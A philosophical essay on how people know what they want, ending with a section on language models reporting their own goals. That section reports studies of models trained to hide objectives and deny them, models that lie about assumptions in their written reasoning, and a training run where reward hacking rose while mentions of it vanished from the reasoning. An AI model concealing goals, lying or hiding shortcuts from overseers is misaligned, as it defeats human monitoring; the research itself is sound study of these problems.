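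The reply is less secure for what she said next, because she spoke of her present preference as well as her past one while holding the wrong photograph. Some volunteers used the present tense, and the researchers classed remarks such as "I simply love this girl" as highly emotional. Suppose a volunteer sincerely says that she prefers the face in her hand. If her preference hasn't already changed, she is wrong about what she prefers now. She would then be making the first two errors in the opening section's table, since she believes that she prefers one face and overlooks her preference for the other.

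The ratings suggest that many preferences had changed by then, since after undetected swaps people on average rated the face they were holding half a point higher. Yet in 43.8% of these cases they returned to their first choice when they saw the pair again. Some may have changed their minds twice. Others may have liked the two faces about equally, leaving little to be right or wrong about. But it would be surprising if none had been mistaken, as they spoke, about which face they preferred. The experiments come closest to refuting infallibility in these cases, but a Cartesian can reasonably deny that a preference about which of two faces is more attractive is an ultimate desire.

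The Cartesian can preserve infallibility by saying that the preference always changed in time to make the statement true, but these preferences would then be ones that someone can reverse in a few seconds with a card trick. Such preferences are not much like the aims that people hope to discover when they ask what they really want. The student, for example, wants to know more than which way she leans this morning.

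The stockings study raises a different problem, although its participants weren't reporting desires. When people say they want something for its own sake, they are partly saying why they want it, and people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were poor at identifying the causes of their own responses. So the Cartesian may be able to defend "I want to be a doctor" while giving up certainty about "I want it for its own sake".

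These studies don't show that people mistake means for ends. A shopper drawn to the pair of stockings on the right doesn't want it as a means to having something from the right. Similarly, a hidden smile can make a thirsty student want a drink more without turning that desire into a desire for something else. To show that people mistake means for ends, an experimenter would need to find people who pursue a thing solely for some further benefit and sincerely deny doing so, which none of these studies attempted.

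Such an experiment would be hard to design. The commentator on Newell and Shanks points out that a fair test of introspection needs someone who really has a reason and an experimenter who knows what it is. It is much easier to design an experiment in which any answer will be wrong. Ultimate desires are even harder to test. Batson's experiments on helping could distinguish goals only by comparing groups, and asking an individual what she wants for its own sake would assume that her introspection is reliable, which is what the experimenter is trying to test. The Cartesian is right that the experiments described here didn't clearly catch anyone in an error about a present ultimate desire, but they gave people very little opportunity to make one.

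## Deciding whether to have another child: how people find out what they want

The volunteers in Lund had a few seconds to say which face they preferred. People who wonder whether they want another child may think about it for months, and they often feel that there is an answer to find. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes one such person, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She is startled, and realizes that she has been thinking about a second child on and off, but she can't tell whether the words are a decision, a question or something else.

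Katherine could easily confuse whether to have another child, all things considered, with whether she wants one. She might want another child but decide against it because she can't afford it, or have a child she doesn't want because she thinks she ought to. Philosophers disagree about how she should find out whether she wants one, and even about whether she needs to look into her own mind to do it.

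### Finding the cause of a daydream

Once the question has come up, Katherine starts to notice that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while putting away clothes her son has outgrown, and that she feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She asks herself why she keeps coming back to this, and tries out an answer, "I think I want another." If that doesn't seem right, she goes on imagining, sometimes deliberately, and notes her reactions. She may also act for a while as if the answer were yes, for example by keeping the baby clothes, to see how it suits her.

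Lawlor calls this "causal self-interpretation". Its reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Katherine keeps having certain images, feelings and snatches of inner speech.
2. A desire for another child would explain them better than anything else she can think of.
3. So she probably wants another child.

Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine is right to conclude that she wants another child. The desire explains why she thinks about babies so much, and accepting that she has it changes what she imagines. She begins to feel hope or excitement, and she asks how they might manage another child rather than whether she wants one. Neither sign is conclusive. Some people so dislike not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of and arrange their lives to fit it. And if Baker is right that judging how much one wants something partly determines how much one wants it, Katherine's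 answer may last because it changed how much she wants another child.

Katherine is wrong if something else is causing the daydreams. Lawlor suggests that she might notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and catch herself wishing she could freeze him at his present age. She then concludes that "what I really want is to have him all over again". If so, "I want another child" was false, even though she did have the images and pangs that led her to say it. She made the same mistake as the man who thinks he wants to move back to his home town when he really wants to be young again.

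Or Katherine might want another child only as a way of reliving her son's first years. She would then be right that she wants another child, but might still be wrong about what she wants for its own sake. Her daydreams could be much the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, she might imagine a second child who is nothing like her son and see whether she is still interested, though she would have to interpret that reaction too.

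Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study is a reason to worry about a method that relies on finding causes. But Katherine may well do better than their shoppers, who answered one question about one choice. She has months of observations and can change her mind as new ones come in.

Shoemaker would say that a rational person needs no such investigation. If she wants something, she will say yes when someone offers it to her, and if she understands what wanting is, she will also say that she wants it. Lawlor replies that if somebody could offer Katherine another child, she would have to pay attention to what the offer made her imagine and feel before she knew what to say.

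### Whether a gin and tonic takes evidence too

Lawlor allows that we know some desires without having to search for them. Someone with flu just knows that she wants to feel better. Quassim Cassam goes further in *What Do You Really Want?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), suggesting that even a diner who orders a gin and tonic relies on evidence. She pictures the drink, or remembers how much she enjoyed one last night, and infers from how this makes her feel that she wants one, so fast that she hardly notices. On this view, she and Katherine differ only in how much work it takes to find out what they want.

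Cassam thinks this explains why people are sometimes wrong about even small wants. The diner may realize as soon as her drink arrives that she didn't want it. She knows what is in the glass, unlike the man in Williams's example, who mistook petrol for gin. But the possibility of error doesn't prove that she inferred what she wanted, because direct ways of knowing can also be unreliable at times. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, describes Carson, whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert during a heat wave. He walks for help until his water runs out, and judges that he wants water. It is hard to believe that he has to infer this.

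Cassam's view is more convincing about larger matters. In Proust's novel, Marcel is sure that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left and learns from his anguish that he still does. Before then, he lacked the evidence he needed. Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, think such a lack of evidence is the main reason important facts about oneself are hard to learn. Cassam also lists failing to draw a conclusion and drawing the wrong one, but Tooming and Miyazono argue that these failures need explaining. Katherine may reason well and still go wrong because what she imagines is ambiguous.

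### Thinking about the child instead

On Byrne's account, Katherine should think about the child rather than herself. Byrne proposes that people typically find out what they want by following a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. An option is desirable in this sense if it has qualities such as being pleasant or excellent, even if it isn't the best one. Someone who would enjoy either of two restaurants can want to go to both, though only one is best. Someone who has to dine with a bore to get his poems published may know that going is best without wanting to go.

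The rule looks unreliable, because people often don't want things that are desirable. If Pam walked to work tomorrow, she would avoid a traffic jam and impress her employers, but she doesn't know this and wants to drive. Byrne answers that people tend to want what they *believe* to be desirable, whether or not they are right. So a person who follows the rule will usually form true beliefs about her own desires, but she would often be wrong if she applied it to Pam's. This would explain why people know their own desires better than other people's, and in a different way, even if they have no inner sense.

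The hard cases are those in which people judge something good but don't want it. Byrne describes someone lying miserably on a sofa who knows that a bike ride would be delightful but has no wish to go. Byrne thinks this person won't apply the rule, because he knows that he intends to stay and that there is nothing good about staying. If he wanted to go, he would get up. Katherine can't use this check, because if she isn't trying for a baby, the reason may be money, her job or her health. She could therefore judge that a second child would be a fine thing, not want one, and have no reason to suspect that she doesn't.

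*Knowing Our Desires*, a short paper on accounts like Byrne's, traces the trouble to how people come to think something is good. Some believe that flossing is desirable only because a dentist told them so. The paper suggests that people instead judge what they want by how attractive a thing *appears* to them. Katherine may then believe her mother that children need siblings and still notice that the prospect doesn't appeal to her. But the paper raises two objections to this version. First, a person can find something attractive without feeling any pull to get it. Second, if desirability seemed to be just a feature of things, small children should assume that everyone wants what they want. In fact they recognize at about two and a half that people want different things, earlier than they recognize that people believe different things. The paper concludes that to know what we want, we have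 to keep "one eye on ourselves".

Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends Byrne's method. Cases where people's desires differ from their judgements about what is desirable are memorable, but they may be rare compared with ordinary cases, such as a father who wants his children to be healthy and thinks their health is desirable. Desire and judgement match in such cases because a person's interests and tastes shape both. Roche adds that people can reject the method's answer when other evidence goes against it. For example, a smoker who has decided to quit, but who keeps checking his watch before his break and picturing a cigarette, can conclude that he wants one.

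This is a reasonable defence of a method that works most of the time. It helps Katherine less, because people seldom ask whether they really want something unless they suspect their judgement doesn't match their desire. At that point, Roche would have her go back to the kind of evidence Lawlor describes.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran holds that Katherine can answer the question of whether she wants another child by asking whether another child is worth wanting and weighing her reasons. In concluding that it is, she forms the desire or endorses one she already had, and she knows what she wants because she has just made up her mind. Moran accepts that she could learn of a desire in other ways, for instance from a therapist. But if she sees no reason for the desire, he thinks that what she has learned "may as well be about some other person".

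This describes decisions very well. If Katherine decides to try for a baby, she doesn't need to study her daydreams to find out that she has decided. It also describes desires that depend on reasons. Someone who wants a new job because she thinks the pay is better normally stops wanting it when she learns the pay is worse.

Moran's account doesn't suit cravings, and he doesn't claim that it does. He treats hunger and fatigue as brute desires that come over a person. But Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, points out that other desires can also persist against a person's judgment. Someone who has decided that it would be better to cycle to work may still want to drive. Moran mentions an activity that appeals to a person *because* it is trivial and disgusting, and agrees that the person can acknowledge this desire as his own. He concedes that his account of belief needs "substantial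 modifications" before it applies to such cases, but according to Webber he doesn't say what these would be.

Lawlor objects that Moran has changed the question, because Katherine could conclude that she has every reason to want a second child and still reasonably wonder whether she wants one. Webber makes a related objection about the phrase "worth wanting". People often don't want what they think is good, so the phrase can't just mean good, but if it means attractive to Katherine, she must already know something about what attracts her before she can deliberate. Moran's account therefore seems to explain how she could settle on an aim, but it assumes she has some other way of knowing the desires she starts with.

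### How the crib looks to her

Webber finds this other way in Jean-Paul Sartre's work. Sartre thought that we experience our desires in how things look and sound, and seldom as forces inside us. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up. A woman running for a tram sees it as something to catch. If she turns her attention from the tram to how it strikes her, she becomes aware of what she wants. Sartre called this shift of attention "pure reflection". Katherine could do the same by noticing whether the empty crib, or the thought of being up at three in the morning, seems inviting or merely tiring.

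Webber uses Daniel, a character in Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, to illustrate what can happen without such reflection. Daniel wants to prove that he isn't the sentimental person others take him for, so he carries his cats to the Seine to drown them, but finds that he can't. Webber thinks Daniel had relied on the sort of evidence about himself that anybody could have, which can be interpreted in more than one way. If he had paid attention to the appeal the cats had for him, he would have known that he wanted to keep looking after them.

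Webber calls this access to desires direct, but a person also has to interpret why a thing appeals to her. The outgrown clothes may touch a woman who misses the baby she had as much as one who wants another. On Sartre's theory, desires also depend on the projects a person has undertaken, and Webber notes that Sartre sometimes says we may need a special kind of psychoanalyst to uncover these projects. In that case, Katherine might be directly aware that she wants a child without knowing what deeper aim the desire belongs to.

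### Katherine has the baby

Marcus makes a different objection to Lawlor's account, that evidence gives Katherine the wrong kind of knowledge. In Marcus's example, Issa is hungry and can't decide what she wants. Her roommate Rudy says it must be ice cream, because she is always glad when she has eaten it and sorry when she has eaten anything else. If she goes to the freezer because of what Rudy said, she is following advice. On another night she wakes up longing for ice cream and heads straight there. She knows her desire from the inside, in a way that lets her act on it, only in this second case.

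Marcus limits this account to wants that involve the prospect of enjoyment. To want something in this sense is to take pleasure in the thought of it, so that the thought moves you to pursue it. Katherine's detective work may help her reach this state, but once she is in it she no longer needs the evidence.

Marcus thinks she can still be wrong, because what people really want is what would give them the pleasure they anticipate. If someone longs for an affair with a film star, has one and is miserable, he only *thought* he wanted it. People can normally be wrong about their own beliefs only if they are repressing something, but Marcus thinks they are wrong about their wants all the time, simply because they misjudge how they will react.

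Tooming and Miyazono continue Katherine's story in a way that tests this. She decides that she wants and values having another child, and has a girl. She doesn't feel the contentment she expected, and finds herself muttering, "That's not what I wanted". They conclude that she didn't value having another child, or did so only superficially, because valuing something requires being disposed to have the appropriate feelings about it. On Marcus's account, she was also wrong about what she wanted. Lawlor's account allows that she may have been right, because if a desire for another child was causing her daydreams, she had that desire, however she felt afterwards.

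Lawlor's answer seems better here, because Marcus's test has the same weakness as Russell's. People can want something, get it and still be disappointed. Marcus grants that there is a sense in which Katherine wanted the child, but treats that sense as secondary, much as we might explain illusions by starting from accurate perception. The comparison is weakened by the fact that disappointment doesn't always show that something was wrong with the desire. Katherine may be disappointed because she has changed since she wanted the child, or because she is exhausted.

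If Marcus is right, however, mistakes about wants should be very common. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, partly because they forget that other things will be happening too. Tooming and Miyazono cite studies in which academics overestimated how sad they would be if they were denied tenure. But people usually predict correctly whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, and some later studies found that they predicted intensity more accurately when the questions were clearer. So Katherine may be right that she would love a second child but wrong about how happy she would be on an ordinary day.

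Some wants don't involve anticipated enjoyment. Marcus gives the example of a parent who divides the breakfast bacon with a ruler because he wants to be fair. Katherine might likewise want a second child so that her son will have family after she dies.

### The accounts compared

| Account | How Katherine finds out | Is the method open to error? | Does it work for ultimate desires? | Does she have an advantage over an observer? |
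|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawlor | She infers a desire from her daydreams and feelings | Yes; something else may be causing them | Only if she also works out why she has the desire | Yes; she has evidence that others lack |
| Cassam | She relies on evidence, as she does even when ordering a drink | Yes; she may lack evidence or misread it | As for Lawlor | Often, but a perceptive friend may do better |
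| Byrne | She asks whether another child is desirable | Yes; she may judge it desirable and not want it | Partly; she can ask whether it is desirable apart from its effects | Yes; her judgements match her own desires best |
| Moran | She makes up her mind in the light of her reasons | Yes; her desires may not follow her judgement | Yes for ends she adopts by deliberating, but not for cravings | Yes; nobody else can make up her mind |
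| Webber | She notices how the prospect strikes her | Probably; the same appeal can fit several desires | It may reveal the desire but not the aim behind it | Yes; only she is directly aware of how things seem to her |
| Marcus | She takes pleasure in the thought of a child | Yes; she may not enjoy what she gets | Yes for wants that involve enjoyment, but not for a wish to be fair | Yes, but only later events can prove her right |

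None of the six methods is very good at telling ends from means. Cortés Bau (2024), in *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, examines Jordi Fernández's explanation of how people know that they want something as a means. On this view, a traveller knows that she wants to catch the bus because she is aware of wanting to get to the airport and of believing that the bus goes there. She knows her other desires from an urge or from valuing the thing. But if Katherine feels an urge to have a baby and is aware of no further purpose, she may still have a further purpose, since Sober's definition of an instrumental desire concerns what keeps the desire going. In Lawlor and Cassam's method, she at least looks for causes, so it is the easiest to extend to the question of what keeps her desire going, though it is also the most laborious.

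Her advantage over an observer is harder to explain than the table suggests. Peterson sets out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. All desires are dispositions.
2. People have privileged access to some of their desires.
3. Nobody has privileged access to a disposition.

The third claim is plausible because Katherine's sister could predict what Katherine is disposed to do from the same past behaviour that Katherine would rely on. Peterson rejects the first, arguing that some desires have a distinctive feeling of attraction, which only the person who has them can feel. This explains well how Carson knows he wants water. Katherine feels attraction too, but she doesn't know what is attracting her.

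### How much of Descartes' claim is left

Infallibility is false on all of these accounts, except perhaps Webber's, and Webber doesn't argue for it. Cortés Bau knows of no defender of the outward-looking method who accepts infallibility. Lawlor finds self-intimation very plausible for simple desires such as thirst, but not for a desire like Katherine's.

Moran keeps the most of what Descartes said about the will. Descartes thought that we perceive our volitions in performing them, and on Moran's account Katherine knows her desire by making up her mind. Moran's brute desires also resemble the passions that Descartes set apart from the will, such as the frightened soldier's urge to run. Marcus partly keeps the idea that willing and perceiving that one wills are the same event, since Katherine's pleasure in the thought of a child is both her desire and how she knows it. But Descartes would not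 have accepted that her knowledge depends on how she feels after the birth.

Webber still holds that self-knowledge is direct. Byrne still holds that we have privileged access to our desires, but on his account Katherine knows her desires better than others do only because her desires tend to match her judgements. She need not be conscious of the desires themselves.

On Lawlor's and Cassam's accounts, Descartes is right about Katherine's daydreams but not about what she wants. Only Katherine is aware of the words "have another" and of the pang when she hears about the pregnancy. Descartes advised people to limit their judgments about their sensations and appetites to what they are inwardly aware of. If Katherine followed this advice, she would correctly say that she keeps thinking about newborns, but she still wouldn't know whether she wants another child.

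## Language models that report their own goals

If Katherine concludes that she wants another child, nobody can check whether she wanted one all along. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a better test. Developers train a model first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to answer questions as a helpful assistant. Experimenters can then train it further, or fine-tune it, on examples of choices that all follow one preference. They know roughly what the model prefers, because they trained that preference in, and they can ask the model about it.

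Researchers can also measure what happens inside the model as it answers, change its internal state directly, and run identical copies under different conditions, which they can't do with a student who says she wants to be a doctor.

Whether a model wants anything depends partly on what a desire is. If wanting something means being disposed to pursue it, a model that reliably picks quiet washing machines may want quiet ones. On Smithies's theory, it would also have to feel pleasure at the thought of them, and nobody has shown that it does. The experiments require only that the model have a stable disposition to choose some options over others.

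### Error, lie and learned talk

Suppose a model's choices all favour quiet washing machines, but when asked, it answers that noise doesn't matter. It may have a false belief about its own preference, or it may have a true belief and lie about it. Or training may have taught it to produce these words in reply to this sort of question without any belief about itself, much as a child learns to answer "Fine, thank you".

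In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) draw the same distinction for a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the answer as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they told people.

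What a model has learned to say about itself can also be true, which makes it harder to recognize as learned. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to.

### Gregor Samsa's washing machine

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. The experimenters gave him a random weight for each attribute. They put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results:

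*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + *p*₄*x*₄ + *p*₅*x*₅

Samsa chooses the machine with the higher total. Suppose his weights are −80 for noise and −20 for price, and two machines differ only in these. A silent machine at the top price scores −20 and the loudest machine at the lowest price scores −80, so he chooses the silent one. The training examples include his choices but not his weights.

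After training, the experimenters worked out which weights best explained the model's choices between new machines. They also asked the model what weights it would use, in separate conversations so that it couldn't infer the answer from its earlier choices. They then compared the two sets of weights by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

Fairly early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. So the model had been choosing by a preference long before it could describe it. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the planted weights accurately, and two of them gave reports that tended to run opposite to their choices.

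Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. Macbeth's choices, for example, were all between flats. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
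|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row matters because most people like high ceilings, so a model could otherwise succeed by common sense. In this experiment, Macbeth was as likely to hate them as to like them. The training in accurate reporting also helped with characters for whom nobody had planted a preference, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

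This design catches false reports well. The false reports are probably not lies, since nobody had given the models a reason to conceal Macbeth's preferences. The design is worse at distinguishing self-knowledge from statements learned in training. Plunkett and colleagues admit that training a model to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have disposed it to state those weights correctly without introspection.

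Atkinson and colleagues try to settle this by examining the models' internals. They estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to a model's choices and how much to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 matched models that chose just as well but reported badly. Accurate reports seem to draw on some of the same stored information as the choices.

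They also found that as reports became accurate, the preference moved to earlier layers (layers are the successive stages of the model's computation). A 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They guess that the model already has some way of putting stored information into words, but that it works only on information stored in early enough layers.

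This is good evidence that the reports are not just learned talk, but the model may have stored a fact about Samsa, such as that he hates noise. It could use that fact both to choose for him and to answer questions, without representing anything about itself. The report may still count as self-knowledge, since on Byrne's account people also find out what they want by thinking about the thing in question and not about themselves. But reporting Samsa's preferences does not yet amount to the model reporting its own.

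Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models more directly about themselves in *Tell me about yourself*. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour without ever telling them that they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. The models then described their new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at it. Again, training in risky choices may simply have produced the self-description as a by-product. A taste for risk also isn't yet an aim, since a gambler may want the thrill or only the money.

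### Goals that a model denies or invents

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, came closer to training an ultimate aim into a model. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and its biases may lead it to give high scores for features nobody wants. According to Cooney and colleagues, Marks's group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward model by exploiting these biases. The trained model refuses to disclose this goal when asked.

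The model also catered to biases that the experimenters had held back from that training. This suggests that its habits served a single aim, since a model with only separate habits would have had no basis for picking up new ones. The experimenters could therefore tell a means from the end it served, which hardly any other study of self-report attempts. But they could not show that pleasing the reward model served no further end. The refusal could be either concealment or a learned response to a certain kind of question.

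To be more confident that they had produced lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained some to assume that the user is a woman and to deny doing so. If someone asks such a model to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the speaker is female and uses feminine endings. If someone asks whether it knows the user's sex, it writes in its reasoning that it does and that it should deny this, and then denies it.

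That is a very clear lie if the reasoning expresses what the model believes. One might object that the reasoning is learned talk too, because the experimenters had trained the model on examples of it. They reply that the assumption also showed up in tasks unlike those in training, which a memorized script wouldn't easily explain.

Methods for detecting lies still depend on a model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that rely instead on a model's internal activity or on the probabilities it gives to its answers. Their typical accuracy on the 13 models was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates the method's accuracy because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

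Models also confess to goals they don't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that models' confession rates for 14 planted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One model had learned from a harmless teacher model and had no planted quirk, but it still "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals, mostly keeping users engaged and gathering their data. The details depended largely on the question.

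This makes other confessions hard to assess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prints a model's answer that opens with a promise of honest reflection, then states that the model has a hidden objective of avoiding talk about flaws in its training and explains how the objective arose. The answer may be true, but its detail isn't evidence of that, just as it wasn't when people explained choices they hadn't made.

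### Planting a thought

Experimenters can also change a model's internal state while they question it, rather than training a preference in. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models in what it calls a pain state. The state changed how a model behaved, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model forms its answer. Yet even when they asked while the state was present, the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

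Vendler gave pain as an example, saying it would be silly to ask people how they know they are in pain. Here the model fails to report a state that has some of pain's effects on behaviour. Whether the model feels any pain is a separate question. The same paper found that a model can be trained to name the state without error, so the information was available to it.

Lindsey had earlier found that a model can sometimes detect concepts planted in its internal activity. To plant "bread", for example, a researcher records the model's activity when it is asked to talk about bread, subtracts its average activity for other words, and adds the difference while the model is answering something else. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100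 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice an injected thought. When it did detect a concept, it usually reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases it can't have inferred the thought from its own words.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of the will. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally replied that it was an accident. If the experimenter also planted the concept of bread at an earlier point in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This report depended on an inner state, as a self-report should, but it was false.

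Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model monitors itself just because it can detect a planted thought. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large, and it would be right nearly every time without any self-knowledge. In Lindsey's trials, a model with a planted thought was also always in an unusual state, so it might have been reacting only to the fact that something was unusual.

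They therefore added trials that used an odd prompt to push the model toward a concept, without altering its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported these concepts as planted thoughts, even when told to distinguish planted thoughts from the effects of a prompt. The researchers could not run the test on Claude, so the result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't refute it.

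*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), however, identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where the model says it occurred. The paper takes this as evidence that the model processes information about its state before it answers, which is more than a simple alarm would do. Models also seem able to learn this kind of reporting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues find that the skill comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report planted concepts and then correctly named one, "volcano", that was not in that training, which it could not have done by repeating a fixed phrase.

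A planted concept isn't a desire, however. A person can notice that bread has come to mind without wanting any.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes the most thorough sceptical case. Blandfort and Pawar measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked the models to predict their own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated at 0.04 with their behaviour.

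Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour at 0.28, and what *other* models said about themselves predicted it at 0.35. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, a separate model also did better than the model itself did with the same record (0.28 against 0.19). Cassam thought a perceptive friend might sometimes know a person's wants better than she does, and in these tests outside sources usually predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

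Models did answer differently about themselves in one respect, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Blandfort and Pawar found that on some evaluations nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model, so there was something distinctive to predict about each model. Those evaluations involved long tasks, though, where a model would have to foresee many steps, so failure to predict its own behavior there is less surprising. People are also poor at this kind of forecast. A smoker can know that she wants to quit and have no idea how often she will give in next month.

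The best-known reply is an older paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and when the researchers changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. So it apparently had some information that the record didn't contain.

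Plunkett and colleagues note that the model could have done this by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. Cassam's diner does something similar when she pictures a gin and tonic to find out whether she wants one. This may be a good method, but it tells her what she would choose and not why. The advantage also doesn't appear everywhere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Song and colleagues in which a model's judgements about its own knowledge of grammar tracked its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

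The experiments with Samsa and Macbeth support the defenders less than they seem to. The planted weights were random, so no one could have guessed them without seeing the models' choices, and the models' reports were much more accurate than such a guess. But the experimenters had worked out the same weights from the models' choices, and they used that result to score the reports. The reports therefore contained some accurate information about the models' preferences, but less than an observer could get by studying enough of their choices.

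### When training changes only the words

Google found that training can change what a model writes about its conduct while the conduct gets, if anything, worse. Developers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run in which a penalty for such shortcuts applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

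| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause of the difference. The run was small and not part of a released product, but it only has to show that this can happen.

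Someone who read only the model's reasoning from the start and end of training would have concluded that it was becoming less inclined to take shortcuts, but that inclination had not weakened at all. Similarly, a boy whose parents punish him for saying that he hates his cousin may stop saying it and go on hating him. The boy presumably knows what he is hiding, but the model need not, because training can make some words rarer without giving it any belief about why it leaves them out.

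So Google's figures can't distinguish lying from a learned habit of omission, and an omission isn't itself a false statement. They also concern a means, since a shortcut is a way of getting a high score. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model that gave a false account of what it was doing, though nobody had set out to make it do so. The researchers had added a penalty, common in this sort of training, that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

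### Asking a model for its ultimate aim

Suppose someone asks a model whether it wants to help people for their own sake, and it answers yes. Its training text contains many such statements by people, and its developers have probably trained it to describe itself as helpful. We would expect the same answer from a model with that ultimate aim, from one that helps only because helping has earned high scores, and from one with no aims at all, so the answer alone is very weak evidence of what the model ultimately wants.

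The experiments would be more useful here if they had tested ultimate aims, but few came near to doing so.

| Study | What it can tell apart | Means or end? |
|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | Accurate reports from false ones, but not self-knowledge from learned talk | Neither; it tests how much an attribute counts |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Also gives some evidence against learned talk | Neither, for the same reason |
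| Betley and colleagues | Accurate reports from false ones | Neither; it tests a tendency |
| Marks and colleagues | A single aim from a set of habits, but not a lie from a learned refusal | Both, though the end may serve a further one |
| Cooney and colleagues | A lie from learned talk, if the written reasoning is honest | Mostly neither; it tests hidden beliefs and behaviour |
| Lindsey | A report that depends on an inner state from a standard phrase | Neither; it tests concepts and one kind of intention |
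| Blandfort and Pawar | Knowledge of oneself from knowledge of AI in general | Neither; it tests predictions of behaviour |

A model's report of its own goal would deserve more trust if nobody had trained the model on answers to that question, if the same model had correctly described goals that researchers had deliberately given it when asked in the same way, and if changing the goal changed the answer. Nobody has yet met all three conditions for a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.

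Even then, "for its own sake" would be the hardest part to check, for the same reason as with Lincoln and the pigs. The phrase means that the aim doesn't depend on a belief about some further benefit. With a model, though, experimenters could do more than imagine a pill. They could run two copies, convince one that helping no longer earns approval or high scores, and see whether it still helps. Batson could put each student in only one group, but the same model would be in both.

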